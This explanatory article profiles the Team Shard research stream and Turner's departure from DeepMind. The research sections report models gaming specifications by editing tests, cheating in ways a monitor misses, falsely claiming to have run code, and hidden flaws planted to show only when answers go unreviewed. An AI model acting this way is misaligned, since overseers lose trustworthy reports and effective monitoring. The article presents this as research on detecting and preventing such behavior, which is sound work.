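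A network that started from random parameters and copied the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This copying, called distillation, works here because the new network learns only what shows in the teacher's outputs. In practice, developers won't have an ideal model to copy, so the team suppressed the unwanted skill with each of three standard unlearning methods, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The new networks were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and some were nearly as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data.

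In arithmetic, distillation helped less when the teacher had been trained with the unlearning method RMU than with MaxEnt, because the RMU teacher was worse. It had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so the team tried damaging the suppressed model only partway and then repairing it. In this method, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), each parameter θ becomes

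θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here N is a random number like those used to initialize a new network, α sets how much damage to do, and β sets the size of the noise. The team used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 in several tests. With those settings, a hypothetical parameter of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give a new value of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the parameter, and the team found that shrinking could work even without noise. The damaged copy then learns from the undamaged suppressed model until it recovers the skills worth keeping.

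A larger α makes the removed skill harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Results were more mixed on Google's Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO made it harder for the model to relearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspected that they had not distilled for long enough, since their data was equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training corpus. That is plausible, but UNDO has shown a clear advantage only on small models built for the experiment.

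Roland and colleagues later confirmed the weakness of ordinary unlearning in their 800-million-parameter models, where a little finetuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect. They did not test distillation as a remedy. Distillation is appealing in practice because companies already distill large models into cheaper ones, and unlearning first would add little cost.

### Recontextualization

In summer 2025, the MATS 8.0 team worked on models that learn to cheat because cheating scores well. Turner lists *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* as the project of one of that summer's scholars, Ariana Azarbal. Specification gaming means scoring well under the rules without doing what their designer wanted.

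In recontextualization, a model generates its response under one prompt and learns from it under another. For example, a model asked to fix a program might edit the tests so that the broken program passes. Training then treats this response as an answer to a different prompt, such as "make the tests pass by any means". If the response scores well, the model becomes more likely to cheat when someone invites it to, but this is meant to reduce how much of the cheating carries over to ordinary requests. The method doesn't change the scoring rules, which is useful when nobody knows how to write better ones.

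A related method, inoculation prompting, uses the permissive prompt for both steps, as Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Recontextualization does not invite the model to cheat while it generates responses. But it still reinforces any cheating that scores well, so it depends on the model distinguishing the two kinds of request.

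The same cohort found that training a model only on its final outputs can still make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

### MATS 9.0: cheating and hidden behaviors

Jake Ward and Shawn Hu, fellows in the winter 2026 round, applied gradient routing to the same problem of cheating, with Turner and Cloud as advisers. A common defense is to subtract reward when a monitor flags cheating, but a model trained this way can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

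Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete. Responses that the monitor flags update only the set to be deleted, at double strength. All other responses update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading it. The model also trains on separate tasks where it can't cheat, with the set to be deleted switched off.

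Ward and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B with number puzzles, in which the model had to return both a solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor always caught, or by removing the rule against using a number twice, which the monitor always missed. With a penalty for flagged cheating, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers, so it would have seemed honest to anyone relying on the monitor.

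With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers during training, but almost never cheated after the team deleted the assigned neurons. On a version of the puzzles that ruled out cheating, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the team skipped the routing but still deleted one set of neurons, the model cheated about 22% of the time.

Absorption may not explain this result. A model that already gets full reward by replacing the test has little to gain from discovering another way to cheat, and the unmonitored kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT training. That alternative explanation can't apply to a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of recorded coding work. Half the recordings contained cheating, and the team labeled only a fifth of those. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT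 model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data did so about 30% of the time. The team acknowledged that a developer may not want a model that ignores such an instruction. Without the instruction, most methods produced little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment also used only one training run per method.

The team chose settings where penalties were known to backfire, and its reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors rather than the AI judges a company might use. In some settings, models trained with GRAFT learned the intended task less well than models trained with penalties. Without the practice tasks, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments.

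Jo Jiao and Boyd Kane's work on finding hidden behaviors also came from this stream. MATS included it among the spotlight talks at its March 2026 symposium, and Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, credit Turner and Cloud with leading the team. They were interested in models that misbehave only in situations an auditor hasn't thought to test. If a model already has a behavior somewhere, it should take less training to make the model show it everywhere. The auditor finetunes a random fraction of the trainable parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behavior, and compares the result with finetuning all of them:

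R = behavior score after training a fraction ÷ behavior score after training all

A high R suggests that the behavior was already there. The team first built five models with hidden flaws, such as praising bad arguments, that appeared only when the system prompt said nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt did not distinguish these models from honest ones, but limited finetuning did.

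They also tested behaviors that nobody had planted. Another group's large automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After finetuning 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. Safety training might make anger and drug advice harder to teach, which would exaggerate the difference. Google's Gemma 3 provides a cleaner comparison. It tends to express distress in long conversations. Finetuning 5% of the parameters was enough to teach it to do so openly, but teaching it to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds took at least 25%.

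The fraction has to be right, because the model learns nothing if the fraction is too small and learns any behavior if it is too large. The best range varied between experiments. The auditor must also suspect a particular behavior and have examples of it, whereas Andrew Mack's earlier search for steering vectors needed no target behavior. A positive result doesn't reveal what triggers the behavior. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behavior, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

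MATS took applications to the stream for MATS 10.0, the summer 2026 round, until January 18, but there seems to be no published research from it yet. MATS scheduled its first autumn round to end on December 4, 2026, so any papers from that round are probably still to come.

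## Who has led the group and how it trains researchers

MATS scholars come for ten to twelve weeks, and the next round brings new ones. On Team Shard, mainly Turner and the name carry over. MATS supplies most of the rest. For the round that starts in January 2027, it offers each fellow $6,400 a month, housing, meals and, in technical subjects, up to $16,000 a month for computing. Its research managers also meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with whatever is holding up a project. A stream can therefore continue without its own office or payroll as long as its mentor wants to run it again.

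According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, a guide for applicants, scholars can also apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months past the end of their round, and roughly 80% of those who recently applied got one. The extension gives them time to finish a paper, and one group of scholars may still be working when the next arrives.

Turner and Cloud advertise Team Shard shirts that anyone can buy for close to cost, but only members can get a colored one.

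### Turner at Google DeepMind

Turner had mentored two MATS rounds by November 2023, when he joined Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team in the Bay Area as a research scientist. He continued to run his MATS stream alongside the job for the next two and a half years.

Turner's research at DeepMind was separate from the scholars' projects. It included the attempt to steer Gemini and consistency training, which he worked on from November 2024 to September 2025. Consistency training teaches a model to respond as it would if irrelevant parts of the prompt were absent, such as a hint about what the user believes or text added around a request to get past safety rules. Turner reported that one version cut the success rate of such added text against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

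For the group's own papers, the scholars trained small networks themselves or used models that anyone can download.

### Alex Cloud

Cloud has a PhD in statistics from North Carolina State University and, according to MATS, did applied research in reinforcement learning at Amazon and the games company Riot Games before moving to alignment. He joined Team Shard as a scholar in MATS 6.0, in summer 2024, with Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Joseph Miller and Evžen Wybitul, and was the first author of the gradient routing paper. When MATS 7.0 started that winter, he was Turner's co-mentor.

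He also joined Anthropic, where he works on alignment science. He was lead author of a paper on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them.

Cloud describes his interest as finding principled ways to build safety-relevant structure into models. That fits most of the group's work since he arrived much better than the earlier steering work. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the change was due to him, but he wrote the paper that began it and then helped supervise the scholars who followed. Alex Infanger, who worked on the distillation project in MATS 7.0, says that Cloud showed him how to design, code and run experiments efficiently, taught him to write well, and has supported his career since.

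### Choosing scholars and projects

Applicants to MATS first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or governance. Those who get through apply to specific streams, which may require interviews, coding tests or writing samples. Streams used to review their own applications from the first stage. MATS's analysis of its admissions, *Stream–applicant matching*, describes MATS 10.0 as the first round with a centralized review.

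Turner and Cloud look for people with an academic background in machine learning, statistics or a related subject, and experience of machine learning projects at a university or in a job. They also want strong programming skills, preferably in Python, and the ability to turn results into a paper. They don't ask for previous work in AI safety, and neither does MATS as a whole. They also don't ask for knowledge of shard theory, although the whole purpose of the 2022 team was to test it.

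Team Shard's mentors settle on a project by talking through ideas with each scholar. In a MATS cybersecurity stream, by contrast, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the scholar. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start of the program, and scholars have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Turner and Cloud are open to "any conceptually motivated empirical ML research" that would help make transformative AI safe. That scope is broad enough to explain why one round could produce both a training method against cheating and a test for hidden behaviors. Scholars traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program and present their results at a symposium at the end.

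### Meetings, lunches and weightlifting

While applications for summer 2026 were open, Turner and Cloud wrote that each of them met every scholar for about 45 minutes a week, and that the team had a weekly lunch in person. In a later version of their page, Turner's meetings and the lunch are unchanged, but the meetings with Cloud are described as "sporadic". In its listing, MATS promises more than two hours of individual meetings a week. That is more than even two 45-minute meetings would provide, so applicants would do well to ask how much meeting time to expect.

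The mentors also say that their stream has some of the highest mentor investment in MATS, and contrast it with "a half-hour call with a remote mentor once a week." But MATS tells all fellows to expect more than that, at least an hour a week with their mentor. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that runs its own stream, offers at least an hour and says that two or three are not uncommon. The 45 minutes of scheduled individual time with Turner is not unusually high, so the mentors' claim depends on the time that members of the stream spend together outside those meetings.

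Ariana Azarbal, who worked on recontextualization, mainly says in her testimonial that she learned to form her own opinions about alignment, turn them into concrete hypotheses and test them. Another former scholar praises Turner's calmness, which made it feel low-risk to have lots of ideas and change direction often. Azarbal adds in a postscript that she also discovered her potential as a weightlifter. The team lifted weights together every Wednesday and Thursday in summer 2025, and Turner led lifting sessions for the whole program in MATS 9.0.

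### Where former scholars went

Turner and Cloud list the later jobs of some former scholars. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on steering GPT-2-XL in MATS 3.0, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is now a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, which works on protecting AI systems from the most capable state attackers. Goldman-Wetzler accepted an offer from Anthropic, where Cloud also works. Luke Marks took a job with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, after MATS 8.0. They say several others have joined Anthropic's fellowship program.

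This is a good list, but the mentors chose it, along with the testimonials, for a page meant to attract applicants. The mentors don't say how many scholars the stream has had or what the others are doing. Two of the four scholars from MATS 6.0 went to Anthropic, which is impressive, but they are from a single cohort. There is also no comparison group. The stream selects people who can already program, run machine learning projects and write papers, and some of them would probably have found jobs in AI safety without it.

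By MATS's count, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, so one would expect many former scholars from almost any stream to have safety jobs. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, scholars across the fifth round rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average and their likelihood of recommending MATS 9.2, and 38% found mentorship the most valuable part of the program. These program-wide figures don't show whether Turner is a better mentor than his colleagues, and scholars' satisfaction at the end of a program is weak evidence of how it affected their research.

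### Turner's departure from DeepMind

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, which would leave no contractual ban on lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk. Turner describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* how he spent months trying to keep Google from agreeing. He got Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. He also wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language and a review body. Google would tell its AI staff in a yearly report if it had overruled that body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, forwarded the proposal to senior policy staff, who by Turner's account never replied to him. On April 27 news broke that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon.

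Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). On May 1, the Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks. Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out, and has said that "nothing's changed about our principles." Turner answers that Hassabis himself co-wrote the February 2025 post announcing the revised principles, which dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner thinks the contract's language about what "should not" happen isn't binding. He credits Google for withdrawing from the bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Much of the account of events inside the company rests on Turner's word, and he tells readers to weight his characterizations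 accordingly, since they can't check them. For example, he infers from the contract's lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to resign.

Turner left on June 9, 2026, without another job, and published a long essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, on July 15. He had been thinking since February that he might do better safety work elsewhere, but believes he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the deal. He concludes that society can't rely on well-meaning insiders to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that around 600 employees had opposed the deal. When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over it. More resignations came to light in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle,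 2026) reported the resignation of research engineer Sofia Liguori. The BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), spoke to several workers who had left DeepMind or were preparing to. Dean left in August to found a startup, but nothing public connects his decision to the contract.

### The group at the end of 2026

By August, Turner was a visiting engineer at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, according to the podcast notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), on which he discussed his resignation. Team Shard stayed open after he left DeepMind because the stream belongs to MATS. In mid-November, MATS still listed it, describing Turner as an independent researcher and Cloud as working at Anthropic.

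It is less clear whether the group has any scholars at the moment. MATS has updated Turner's employer in its listing but still describes him as working on "training invariants into model behavior", as it did in December 2025, when he was at DeepMind, so parts of the listing may be old. MATS also doesn't specify a round in the listing. Its next round runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027. The listing is good evidence that Turner and Cloud have not closed the stream, but it doesn't establish that they mentored anyone this autumn or will do so in January.
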